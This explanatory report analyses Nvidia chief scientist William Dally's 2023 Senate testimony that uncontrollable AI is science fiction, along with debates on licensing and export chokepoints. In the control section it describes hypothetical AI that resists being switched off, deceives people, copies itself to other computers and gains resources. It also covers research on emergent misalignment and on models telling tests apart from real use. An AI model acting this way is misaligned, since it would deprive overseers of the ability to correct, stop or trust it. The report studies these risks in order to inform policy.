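# William Dally's September 2023 Senate testimony on AI: control, licensing and chokepoints

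## The hearing and the proposal before it

On September 12, 2023, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The subcommittee was weighing whether companies should need a government license to develop advanced AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The two senators had released a one-page outline for an AI law the week before. Blumenthal invited criticism of the outline and hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

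The hearing was the subcommittee's third on AI in 2023, and it took place less than a year after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. In May the senators had heard from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University, and in July a second hearing covered principles for regulation, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The day after Dally testified, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was due to host his first AI Insight Forum behind closed doors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was on the guest list, as Miller (2023) reported in *Transcript*, and so was Brad Smith of Microsoft, who testified alongside Dally. Hawley thanked Smith for also taking questions in front of the press and the public.

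The session ran from 2:35 to 4:52 p.m. in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building. Seven senators took part, some leaving and returning between votes.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The outline's formal title is *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. It has five parts, and the first is a licensing regime: a rule that a company may not build, release or use certain AI systems without government permission, which the government can refuse or withdraw. In the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, the regime would cover companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the example, or "models used in high-risk situations," with facial recognition as the example. These companies would register with a new, independent oversight body. To hold a license, a developer would have to:

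- register information about its AI models;
- run a risk-management program;
- test models before deployment, that is, before putting them to use or offering them to others;
- have a program of data governance, meaning rules for the data it collects and uses;
- report adverse incidents.

The oversight body could audit applicants and might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also track AI's economic effects, including those on jobs. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to keep the industry from capturing its regulator.

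The one-page proposal sets no threshold for "sophisticated" and does not settle whether a company needs a license before it trains a model or only before it releases one. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described the plan as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, summarized it as licensing companies "engaged in high-risk AI development." Both descriptions put the burden on developers, and Dally would tell the senators that the development stage is hard to regulate.

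The second part deals with liability. The oversight body could act against AI companies whose systems violate privacy or civil rights or cause other recognized harms, and the people harmed could sue. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. It would also directly prohibit some harms that had already appeared, including explicit deepfakes of real people made without their consent, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and election interference.

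The framework's national security section calls for export controls (government limits on supplying a technology abroad), sanctions and other restrictions. These would limit the transfer of advanced AI models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations. Of the framework's five parts, this was the most directly relevant to Nvidia's sales.

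The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by some other technical means. A public database would collect information about models and serious failures. The last part, on consumers and children, would require companies that use AI in high-risk or consequential situations to have "safety brakes," including notice to the people affected and a right to have a human review the decision. It would also give consumers control over how AI systems use their personal data and set strict limits on generative AI involving children.

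### The witnesses

Dally is a computer architect. Applied Materials' profile *Bill Dally* describes his early work at the California Institute of Technology on how messages travel through the network inside a parallel computer, and the experimental parallel machines he then built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He spent 12 years at Stanford, where he chaired the computer science department, and joined Nvidia as chief scientist in January 2009. By 2023 he held 120 patents and ran a research group of more than 300 people. The White House's *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors* (2021) lists him among 30 outside experts advising the government on science and technology, along with Lisa Su, the head of Nvidia's rival AMD, and describes him as a frequent consultant to defense and intelligence agencies.

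Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. In 2023 its largest business was selling GPUs, along with related networking equipment and software, for data centers, where the big cloud companies were building capacity for generative AI. NVIDIA (2023) reported revenue of $13.51 billion for the quarter that ended on July 30, 2023, including $10.32 billion from data centers. For the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, about seven times as much, including $89.0 billion from data centers.

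The GPU was first made for video games. Dally told the senators that Nvidia invented it in 1999 and saw that it could in theory speed up any work that divides into many simultaneous calculations. Neural networks, the layered programs behind modern AI, require this kind of work. In 2012 researchers trained the network AlexNet on two Nvidia GPUs and won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Much of the research that followed ran on the same hardware.

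Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, supported the framework, including licenses, and urged the senators to add more about AI's public benefits. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that transparency, bias mitigation and ethical principles are "half measures" that do not protect the public without binding law.

Dally made three main claims in his testimony. First, he called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality." (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks; Dally didn't define it.) He said that an AI model is a program and that people decide what to connect to its output, so for any critical use they can keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the output before it takes effect. Second, he said that the law can effectively regulate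 a model's use and deployment, but that its creation will be hard to regulate because developers can go elsewhere. Third, he said that no nation, "and certainly no company," controls a chokepoint in AI development. A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls it controls everything downstream.

Much of the argument about control and licensing concerned "frontier models," and the witnesses did not all mean the same thing by the term. It ordinarily means general-purpose AI models at or beyond the most capable now in use. Smith spoke in roughly that sense of "the most advanced" models, and used GPT-4 as an illustration. Dally (2023) defined frontier models more narrowly in his written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally*, as "next-generation, gigantic-scale models" that vastly exceed anything then available. His definition excludes ChatGPT, Google's Bard,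 Baidu's Ernie and Meta's Llama as they stood in 2023, on the ground that millions of users had already explored them and their limits were well understood. The framework's example of a model that should require a license was therefore probably not a frontier model by Dally's definition.

### The voluntary commitments and Nvidia's safeguards

On the day of the hearing, Nvidia also signed the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had been collecting from AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made them in July. Nvidia was in the second group, with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

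The companies made eight commitments. They promised to test their models by red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its flaws, and to look in particular for ways a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They would share information about risks with governments and with each other. They would guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. They would reward outsiders who report weaknesses, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what major new models can and cannot do. The last two commitments, which are looser, were to prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

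The scope of the voluntary commitments changed between July and September. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. A company well behind OpenAI could have released one model after another without the promises applying to any of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version that Nvidia endorsed, sets the threshold at the signing company's own most advanced model. Because Nvidia's main business was chips, this change is probably what brought its next model under the promises.

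Neither scope clause covers hardware. Nvidia promised nothing about what its customers would train on its GPUs, although that was where it had the most influence on AI development. The September text also includes no inspector or penalty. The companies intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same subjects took effect, and the administration described the commitments as a "bridge to government action."

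Dally described Nvidia's own safeguards partly in his opening statement and more fully when Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked what the company had done. NeMo Guardrails, open-source software that Nvidia released in April 2023, can stop a language model from responding to inappropriate prompts and catch offensive answers before they reach the user. Nvidia also publishes model cards, short documents that state where a model came from and what data went into its training. Its testing depends on a model's intended use. Nvidia checks some models for bias, such as assuming that a doctor is a man, and checks that BioNeMo, a variant that Dally said medical professionals use, gives safe advice. The company also has internal guidance on assessing and managing its models' risks. Klobuchar also asked about Picasso, an image generator that Nvidia trained on the photo agency Getty's library,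 and Dally said that the people who supplied the pictures get paid when customers use it.

These are real measures, but Dally gave no results for any of them. He did not say how often NeMo Guardrails catches bad answers, or name any model that Nvidia held back after a test. Except for NeMo Guardrails, which any developer may choose to adopt, the measures apply only to what Nvidia builds. Hartzog objected that such practices were necessary but not sufficient, because they can create the illusion of having done enough while the financial incentives stay the same.

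### The record

Dally gave his views in a written statement, a much shorter version that he read aloud, answers to questions at the hearing, and later written answers to three more. The written statement is the longest of these, at eight pages with the cover, and more than half of it covers company history and what AI might do for medicine, teaching, business and the climate. In it, Dally wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements," but in the spoken version he said they "could be," and only "when necessary." He also left the definition of a frontier model out of the spoken version.

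The official transcript is the safest source for what was said at the hearing. Nvidia's own account, Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, gives the hearing the title of the one in May. It also quotes a remark about training "large language models" with Getty, but in the transcript Dally is talking about images.

The senators directed little of their questioning to Dally. After the opening statements, he speaks about 20 times in the transcript and Smith about 100. The gap is partly due to Hawley's frequent interruptions of Smith, because each interrupted fragment counts as a separate turn, but the senators were plainly more interested in questioning Microsoft. Hawley pressed Smith on the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, on jobs and on the company's research centers in China, and asked Dally nothing aloud.

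Senators asked Dally several questions about deepfakes. He recommended that cameras and recorders sign authentic images and voices so that anyone can verify them later, and that AI-generated material carry a label. He preferred disclosure to a ban for election deepfakes, since AI-generated content "is speech." John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether a consumer is entitled to know that content came from a "robot" and who owns the robot. Dally said that in most cases a consumer is entitled to know that content came from a robot. He said he would probably want to know who owned it, but he was not sure that disclosing the owner should be a requirement.

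His three main claims came up in only a few exchanges. Blumenthal asked how to keep science fiction from coming true. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the law should set the threshold for requiring a license, and how anyone could police a model small enough to carry around. Dally prompted the exchange on chokepoints by asking to comment after Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear technology.

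Hawley asked his questions in writing after the hearing. They covered access to semiconductors, how an invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia, and how the United States could stay ahead in AI. Dally answered each in one sentence (Dally, 2023, *Questions for the Record*). He answered the question about staying ahead in AI by saying that the country should promote policies that let every industry benefit from AI and that keep markets worldwide open to US firms.

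## Can AI escape human control?

Dally's "science fiction" claim was a reply to the fear that frontier models will evolve into something that escapes human control and causes harm. His written statement attributes this fear to "some pundits" and gives his reasons for rejecting it more fully than he did at the hearing, where he cut them to two sentences.

### Dally's argument

Dally's reasoning has five steps:

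1. An AI model is a software program, "not a nuclear reactor." It turns inputs into outputs.
2. Developers decide which tasks they want a model to perform and then train it for those tasks. It "can do only what we train it to do."
3. A model stays where people put it, and it can affect only the things that people have connected to its outputs.
4. People choose those connections, so they decide how much power a model has. They can keep a human in the loop for any activity they wish.
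5. AI models therefore "will never seize power by themselves."

Dally gives the example of a model that answers typed questions. Its developers have not trained it to drive a car, fly an airplane or run the power grid, and they have not connected it to any of these, so it has no way to take control of a car even if it can explain how to drive one.

Dally granted that developers may not foresee everything a model will do, but argued that the way people build and connect a model still limits what it can do. If his argument is right, it applies to a model of any ability, because the limits come from the people around the model.

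### Blumenthal's challenge

In the first round of questions, Blumenthal paraphrased Dally as saying that autonomous AI is science fiction. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told Dally that "science fiction has a way of coming true" and asked how to counter the public's fear and keep the fiction from becoming real. Dally corrected him, saying he had meant AGI that gets out of control, and that autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles are in use "all the time."

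Dally then said that the way to keep control is to have a human in the loop "for any really critical application," so that a person stands between a model's output and any grievous harm it could cause. He argued that a model can't do harm if people don't connect its output to anything harmful. As long as people are careful about this, he thought, AI will not shut down the power grid or make airplanes fall out of the sky.

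Self-driving vehicles do not fit this rule well. Their software steers and brakes with people on board and nearby, and nobody approves each action. Engineers and regulators can control the vehicles in other ways, such as testing them first and limiting where they may drive, but that control is looser than what Dally recommended to the senators.

In his opening statement, Dally said that humans "will always decide" how much decision-making power to give AI. Under questioning, he added a condition, saying that people can keep control if they are careful. This claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't answer Blumenthal's question about how to make sure that people keep control. Senators had five minutes each, and Blumenthal gave the floor to Hawley without pressing the point.

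### The case the subcommittee heard in July

The word "pundits" poorly describes two prominent computer scientists who had told the same subcommittee seven weeks earlier that loss of control is a real risk. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent a decade studying how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

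*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* explains that developers have usually built AI to achieve objectives that people give it. The danger is an objective that leaves out something people care about, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A capable enough system might prevent human interference, acquire resources or deceive people because doing so would help it reach its objective. Russell added that a machine would only need to be competent to do this, not conscious.

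Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. No contract covers every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording while defeating its purpose. With some goals, an AI might also conclude that it cannot finish its task if someone turns it off, which could lead to conflict when someone tries. Bengio conceded that this may sound like science fiction but called it "sound and real computer science."

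Both witnesses, Bengio and Russell, were uncertain about when human-level AI would arrive. Bengio thought it could be anywhere from a few years to a couple of decades away. Russell did not think that language models alone would become AGI and listed several missing breakthroughs, including a way for AI to plan over long periods. But he also warned against betting that such breakthroughs won't happen. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine," and the next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Dally's argument differs from Rutherford's because it is less about what technology can do than about who decides how to use it.

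Dally and Bengio disagreed mainly over whether those decisions would hold. Dally assumed that a model stays where people put it, however capable it becomes. Bengio asked senators to imagine a superhuman AI with internet access, a bank account and expert hacking skills, and asked whether anyone could guarantee that it would not copy itself to other computers, earn money or pay people to do things for it. The fact that an AI is a program does not rule this out, since computer viruses are also programs and spread to machines whose owners never chose to run them.

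### What a model learns in training

Dally described training as a process in which developers choose tasks and then teach them, which fits older AI better than language models. In Russell's account of how OpenAI made ChatGPT, the model first learned to predict the next word in several hundred billion words of text. It then learned to respond like a conversation partner from sample conversations between paid participants. Training on human rankings of its answers reduced racist remarks and dangerous advice but did not eliminate them. Nobody gave the model a complete list of tasks. Russell suspected that a model trained to imitate human writing also picks up some of the goals behind the writing, such as persuading or selling, and said that developers had no way to find out which ones.

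Russell's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 declared its love for the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and told him to leave his wife. Hawley confronted Smith with the same episode at the September hearing, where Dally was also a witness. Smith answered that Microsoft "didn't envision that use" and had fixed the problem by the next day. The episode supports both sides, because nobody had trained the chatbot to break up a marriage, but Microsoft could still restrict it, at first by limiting conversations to five prompts.

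Dally's written testimony contains the best evidence in the 2023 record against his premise that a model can do only what people train it to do. In the paragraph just before the science fiction claim, he wrote that frontier models "may possess unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities," and that developers must therefore be especially thoughtful. He left this passage out of what he read to the senators. It is hard to reconcile with his premise unless "what we train it to do" includes whatever training happens to produce, and on that reading the premise is no longer reassuring.

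Dally could still argue that limiting a model's connections keeps it under control, because a hidden ability does little damage if the model's output only reaches a screen. But people decide what to connect a model to partly based on what they think it can do. If an ability is hard to detect, they may give the model access they would have refused had they known about it.

Later research weakens the premise further. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterward, some of the model's answers on subjects unrelated to code contained malicious advice or the view that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had not trained it to produce either. They chose the flawed code on purpose, so the result shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

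### What people connect a model to

Bengio had already answered the question-answering example in his own testimony, before Dally gave it. He wrote that it is "fairly easy" to turn a system like ChatGPT into one that acts on the internet without a human in the loop. His example was AutoGPT, a program built around OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a program prompts the model for a plan, passes the model's text to other software as commands, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. The model still only produces text, which the surrounding program turns into actions.

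Text can also have effects through people and businesses. Russell pointed out that by mid-2023, AI systems could already send email, post on social media, buy goods and services online, and hire people. The services for sale included making DNA to order.

Strictly speaking, none of this contradicts Dally, because a person had to write AutoGPT and a person has to start it. But the person who makes the connection doesn't have to be the model's developer. The "we" in Dally's statement that an AI "resides exactly where we put it" includes the company that trained the model, its customers and anyone else with access. These people do not all have the same aims or take the same care.

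The danger was small at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified alongside Bengio and Russell at the Senate Judiciary Committee's July hearing. According to the committee's transcript, he said that systems like AutoGPT were "not particularly effective," though he thought they were an early sign of what was to come.

That future came quickly, and AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools, are now an ordinary product. By December 2026 the strongest of them often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone can experiment with some of them. TechSpot (2026) described how developers used the open-source platform OpenClaw to have agents launch social applications and creative projects. Dally's example, a model that only answers questions, is no longer typical of how people use the technology.

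Dally was right that people make these connections, and in most cases they can also undo them. But he did not discuss how strong the incentives to make them would be. An agent that can send an email is more useful than a chatbot that can only draft it, so a company that keeps its model disconnected loses sales to competitors that connect theirs.

### A person between the output and the harm

The same pressure applies to keeping a human in the loop. Approving every output takes more time as the number of outputs grows. Suppose a state let an AI issue prescriptions and at first required a doctor to approve each one. Once the system had a good record, officials might let the doctor review its decisions only afterward, and later check only a sample.

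Only the first stage would put a person between the output and the patient, as Dally's definition requires. Later reviews could catch a pattern of errors but not stop any particular prescription. Each step might be reasonable, especially for mild conditions and familiar drugs, but the person would still end up out of the loop.

A human in the loop also has to notice mistakes. Bengio testified that people tend to follow a computer's fallible recommendations, and warned of grave consequences if this happened in a nuclear crisis. Dratsch and colleagues measured this tendency in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right, and even the most experienced got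 fewer than half right.

That study appeared a few months before Dally told the senators in writing that AI would help radiologists interpret scans and save thousands of lives. He may well be right, because an AI that is usually correct can improve results overall even if doctors seldom catch its mistakes. But the finding is a problem for his argument about control, because human approval adds little protection if the person approves nearly everything. He relied on that approval as the safeguard against the AI's mistakes, and people in this experiment did worst when the AI was wrong.

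### Smith's safety brakes

Smith took a position between Dally's and the July witnesses'. He told the senators that he wanted the threats people worry about to "remain part of science fiction," and that this would require law. He proposed a mandatory safety brake for AI that runs critical infrastructure such as the power grid, the water supply or a city's traffic. Smith compared it to a circuit breaker in a house and, in his written testimony, to the brake that Elisha Otis developed to catch a falling elevator. City building codes later made elevator brakes compulsory.

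In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) proposed that regulators first define which AI systems need a brake, meaning a way to detect unintended behavior and shut the system off. They could start with highly capable systems that make decisions affecting large networks, control physical equipment, work at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm if they failed. Developers would have to build in the brake, and companies using the system would have to test the system regularly and prove that they could operate the brake. The system could run only in licensed data centers, where operators would have another way to stop it if the first brake failed.

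The Blumenthal–Hawley framework also uses the term "safety brakes," but for milder measures such as notice and human review. Smith's version is closer to what Russell had asked for at the July hearing, which was to require all providers to include an off switch that works on every copy of a system, and to use it if the system starts to replicate itself. When Blumenthal asked about safety brakes at the same hearing, Amodei supported them, arguing that tests will sometimes pass a system that turns out to be unsafe.

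Software that balances a power grid may have to act faster than anyone can review and approve its decisions, but an operator with a brake can still shut it down. Smith also accepted that people might fail to keep control unless the law required it, which Dally's written argument does not consider. The brake proposal would cover only infrastructure, so it would not apply to an agent that does damage through email and online purchases. It also assumes that someone notices the trouble in time and that the system does not interfere with the switch. The second assumption fails in Bengio's scenario, in which an AI works out that it must not be turned off. Smith's backup brake in the data center helps here because it does not depend on the application that has gone wrong.

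Smith acknowledged that relatively few AI systems had this kind of control over critical infrastructure in 2023. He wanted the rules written before such systems became common.

### How near the risk is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), written by an international group of experts that Bengio chaired, concluded that current AI systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of escaping human control. It also found that AI was improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that models more commonly distinguished tests from real use. This makes test results less trustworthy, including those that suggest a model is safe. The report's conclusion supports Dally's claim for present systems. But his claim was about frontier models, which he defined as models far beyond anything available in 2023, and he did not limit it to any period.

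Nvidia's public position has hardly changed. In July 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction" and said the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense," according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. Huang argued that scaring people away from AI is the greater danger and suggested that some companies stress safety because they hope for rules that favor them. Nvidia also has an interest, since it sells chips to the companies that build the most advanced models, but a company's motives don't settle whether its argument is sound.

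Four months before that interview, Huang had said, "I think we've achieved AGI." TechSpot reported that he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI as AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang noted that Fridman had not said the company must last, and put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. The two statements are consistent, because AI could be general without being uncontrollable. But anyone who thinks AGI has arrived can no longer dismiss the fear of losing control by calling AGI imaginary. Any reassurance must instead be based on how people train, connect and supervise these systems.

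Dally does not appear to have returned to the claim in public, and his written answers after the hearing do not mention it.

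## Should the law license frontier models or regulate their use?

Dally argued that people keep control of AI by choosing where to use it. If he is right, the law should mainly regulate use. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework started by regulating developers instead. Dally's response to it was narrower than a flat rejection of licenses for frontier models.

### Dally's position

In his written statement, Dally argued from existing rules. He noted that a medical chatbot must comply with the Food and Drug Administration's rules, that lending law makes no exception for AI, and that driving, flying, medicine and banking all require licenses. From this he concluded that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be" licensed. In his spoken testimony, he put this more softly but added that the requirements could be "enhanced," which suggests something beyond the current rules.

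Both versions are about services in particular sectors. Neither proposes or rules out a license for a general-purpose model. On frontier models, the written statement only encourages policymakers to work with industry on people's concerns. It is clearer about startups. Dally thought the government should regulate the thousands of startups working on foundation models like "any other business."

Ossoff pressed Dally on what standard should decide which models need a license for deployment and which anyone may deploy without oversight, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Dally called this a tough question, because the law has to weigh a model's risks against the freedom of academics and entrepreneurs to try ideas "without huge barriers." When Ossoff pointed out that Congress would have to define the law's scope in words, Dally said it depends on the application. A model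 that chooses a medical procedure can badly harm a patient, while one that controls a building's temperature can at worst waste some power or leave people a little uncomfortable. He wanted the law to cover uses with "high consequences if the model goes awry."

This works well for models that do one job. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model might advise a doctor and run a thermostat, and its developer releases it before anyone knows all its uses. Some of the worst uses also fall outside any regulated sector, and nobody would apply for a license for them. Earlier in the hearing, Smith asked Ossoff to imagine an academic's open-source model that does only four things well, compared with 10,000 for GPT-4, but that someone could use to create the next pandemic virus.

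Dally also favored a light approach to AI-generated election content, preferring disclosure to a ban. Klobuchar, Hawley and two other senators had introduced a bill that day to ban such content when it was deceptive, but Dally thought a ban would set "a dangerous precedent."

### A model on a USB drive

Ossoff then asked how anyone could police a dangerous model that is easy to move once a developer has trained it. Dally agreed that models are "very portable" and said that even very large ones would fit on a large USB drive. This is easy to check for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model weights, and developers commonly store each one in two bytes:

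175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 billion bytes, or 350 gigabytes.

In 2023, stores already sold USB drives that could hold a 350-gigabyte model. A model ten times as large would take up 3.5 terabytes and still fit on a portable drive, and developers can often shrink the file by storing each number less precisely.

Because of this, and because people can train models in data centers anywhere in the world, Dally concluded that the law can effectively regulate the use and deployment of models but that their creation will be "hard to regulate." He told Ossoff that "if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else," and that the United States might lose its best developers to countries with a friendlier "regulatory climate."

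The size of a model's file matters for containing the finished model, because a government can't recall every copy once the weights leak or the developer publishes them. It doesn't affect whether anyone can notice the training. In his written statement, Dally says that GPT-3 ran on thousands of Nvidia GPUs. An operation of that size needs a data center, a great deal of electricity and a supplier, so an inspector could find it without finding the drive that holds the model, at least in a country that cooperates.

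Portability also complicates the other half of Dally's conclusion. Ossoff asked how anyone could know who was loading a small model onto a device that isn't even online, and Dally's answer didn't address this question about use. Regulators can oversee how a hospital or bank uses AI because they already know where to find it. They have far less control over a person with a copied model file and a private computer, and the easiest time to prevent harm by that person may be before the file exists.

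Dally's warning about developers leaving is stronger, but it applies only to licenses for training, which give developers a reason to train in another country. If a country instead requires a license to sell or offer a model to its residents, training abroad doesn't exempt the developer.

### Smith's license to deploy

Ossoff asked Smith whether the license would be for training a model, selling it or using it. Smith said that the answer might vary but that "mostly" it should be a license to deploy. Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into its Office software. Smith said he meant something closer to a license for GPT itself, which its developer would need before offering it. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing plane as safe before United Airlines can fly it.

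In his written testimony, Smith also suggested that, before release, developers give advance notice of large training runs, assess models for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test them extensively. Monitoring would continue after release. The regime would apply only to a small class of highly capable models, since he thought most AI models in use did not need new legislation. Existing agencies would keep their own responsibilities, so the Food and Drug Administration would still approve drugs. Data centers that run the most capable models would need a separate license, with requirements for security and for knowing who their customers are.

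Dally and Smith were therefore closer in their views than they seemed. Both thought the law should apply mainly at deployment. They differed on whether releasing a powerful general-purpose model should itself require permission, or whether that should depend on how someone later uses it.

Smith's own testimony reveals a weakness in the comparison with aircraft. Engineers know what a plane is for and can test it under the conditions it will meet. Smith wrote that the limits of what a frontier model can do may only become clear in practice, for example through controlled releases to users. A regulator who must certify a model before release would not yet have that evidence. Certification can also fail when the product is well understood. Blumenthal mentioned that other countries looked to the United States to approve the redesign of the Boeing 737 MAX, but the FAA had also approved the original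 design, and 346 people died in two crashes.

Another objection is that licenses protect the companies that can afford them. After the hearing, GeekWire suggested to Smith that only so many companies have the lawyers and money to get through such a process. Smith agreed that the point was critical and said that a regime open to only a few companies would be "a huge step backwards." He had told Ossoff much the same. But his plan would have required developers of highly capable models to use licensed data centers, which would have sent customers to Microsoft, one of the largest companies that rent out data centers. Nvidia had the opposite interest, since it gains when many developers need chips, and Dally told the senators that AI tools should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms."

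Smith conceded that he had no full answer for open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. His written testimony lists the effect on them among the "critical consequences" that Congress still had to consider. They are hard to regulate because a developer who has published a model's weights can't monitor every user or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Smith said Microsoft was trying to build protections into its data centers so that open-source models could run there safely, but people can also run these models elsewhere because, as Dally pointed out, a model can be carried on a USB drive.

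### Hartzog's objection to regulating use alone

Hartzog (2023), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, disagreed with Dally at a more basic level. He rejected the "common refrain" that lawmakers should regulate uses of technology and not the technology itself. In his view, a design is never neutral, because it makes some things easier and others harder. Facial recognition makes people easier to watch, whoever operates it. He wanted courts and regulators to treat a harmful AI design the way product liability law treats a defective product.

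He also counted audits, assessments and certifications among his half measures. Besides design rules, he proposed duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, which would bar a company from using AI against the interests of people who depend on it. American law has long placed such duties on people in positions of trust. He wanted to ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and fully automated hiring and firing.

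Licensing has a modest place in this plan. Hartzog described it as "one way" to make an institution prove that it deserves trust before it enters the market, so that the public does not have to prove harm afterward. But he also saw a limit to enforcement, telling Ossoff that tracking every step in the making and spread of AI would take more surveillance than the country had ever seen and still wouldn't work perfectly.

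Dally said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle," while Hartzog wrote that "the toothpaste is never out of the tube." Dally is right about published algorithms and weights, which no law can take back. Hartzog's point is stronger for commercial products, since a ban on emotion recognition at work can succeed even if the software remains on thousands of hard drives. Such a ban also regulates use, but much more strictly than Dally had in mind.

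Hartzog later applied the same criticism to the Biden administration. *Against AI Half Measures*, a 2025 essay by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, described the administration's AI reporting and testing measures as "bare-minimum" guardrails.

### Compute thresholds

Smith had told GeekWire that the executive branch would probably move faster than Congress. Ossoff had asked about thresholds, and the order President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set them by number of operations. Companies had to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations and share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold could cover a small but dangerous model of the kind Smith described, though only if its developer trained it mainly on biological data.

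The order regulated the creation of models, and no leading developer left the country because of it. This is only slight evidence against Dally, because companies had to report their training rather than get permission for it, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct.

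Counting operations is attractive because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But the number doesn't measure what the model can do. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a fifth each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, so an equally capable model would soon fall far below the threshold.

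DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a capable model below the threshold. DeepSeek reports that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The model scored about as well as GPT-4o on many standard tests.

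This example supports Dally's reluctance to draw the line at a model's size. It doesn't support drawing the line at the application instead, because evaluators can also test directly what a model can do. Those tests require an existing model, so they suit a rule about deployment better than a rule about whether training may begin. Training can still be visible when it takes fewer operations, as DeepSeek used about 2,000 Nvidia GPUs for nearly two months.

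### From licenses to evaluations

Congress did not pass the Blumenthal–Hawley framework in 2023 or later. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators published an AI policy roadmap asking committees to work out when the law should require testing before deployment. The roadmap did not propose licensing developers.

Industry support for licenses also weakened. In May 2023, Altman told Blumenthal's subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Two years later, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. His later view resembles Dally's concern about staying ahead, but one company's change of mind doesn't show whether licensing could work.

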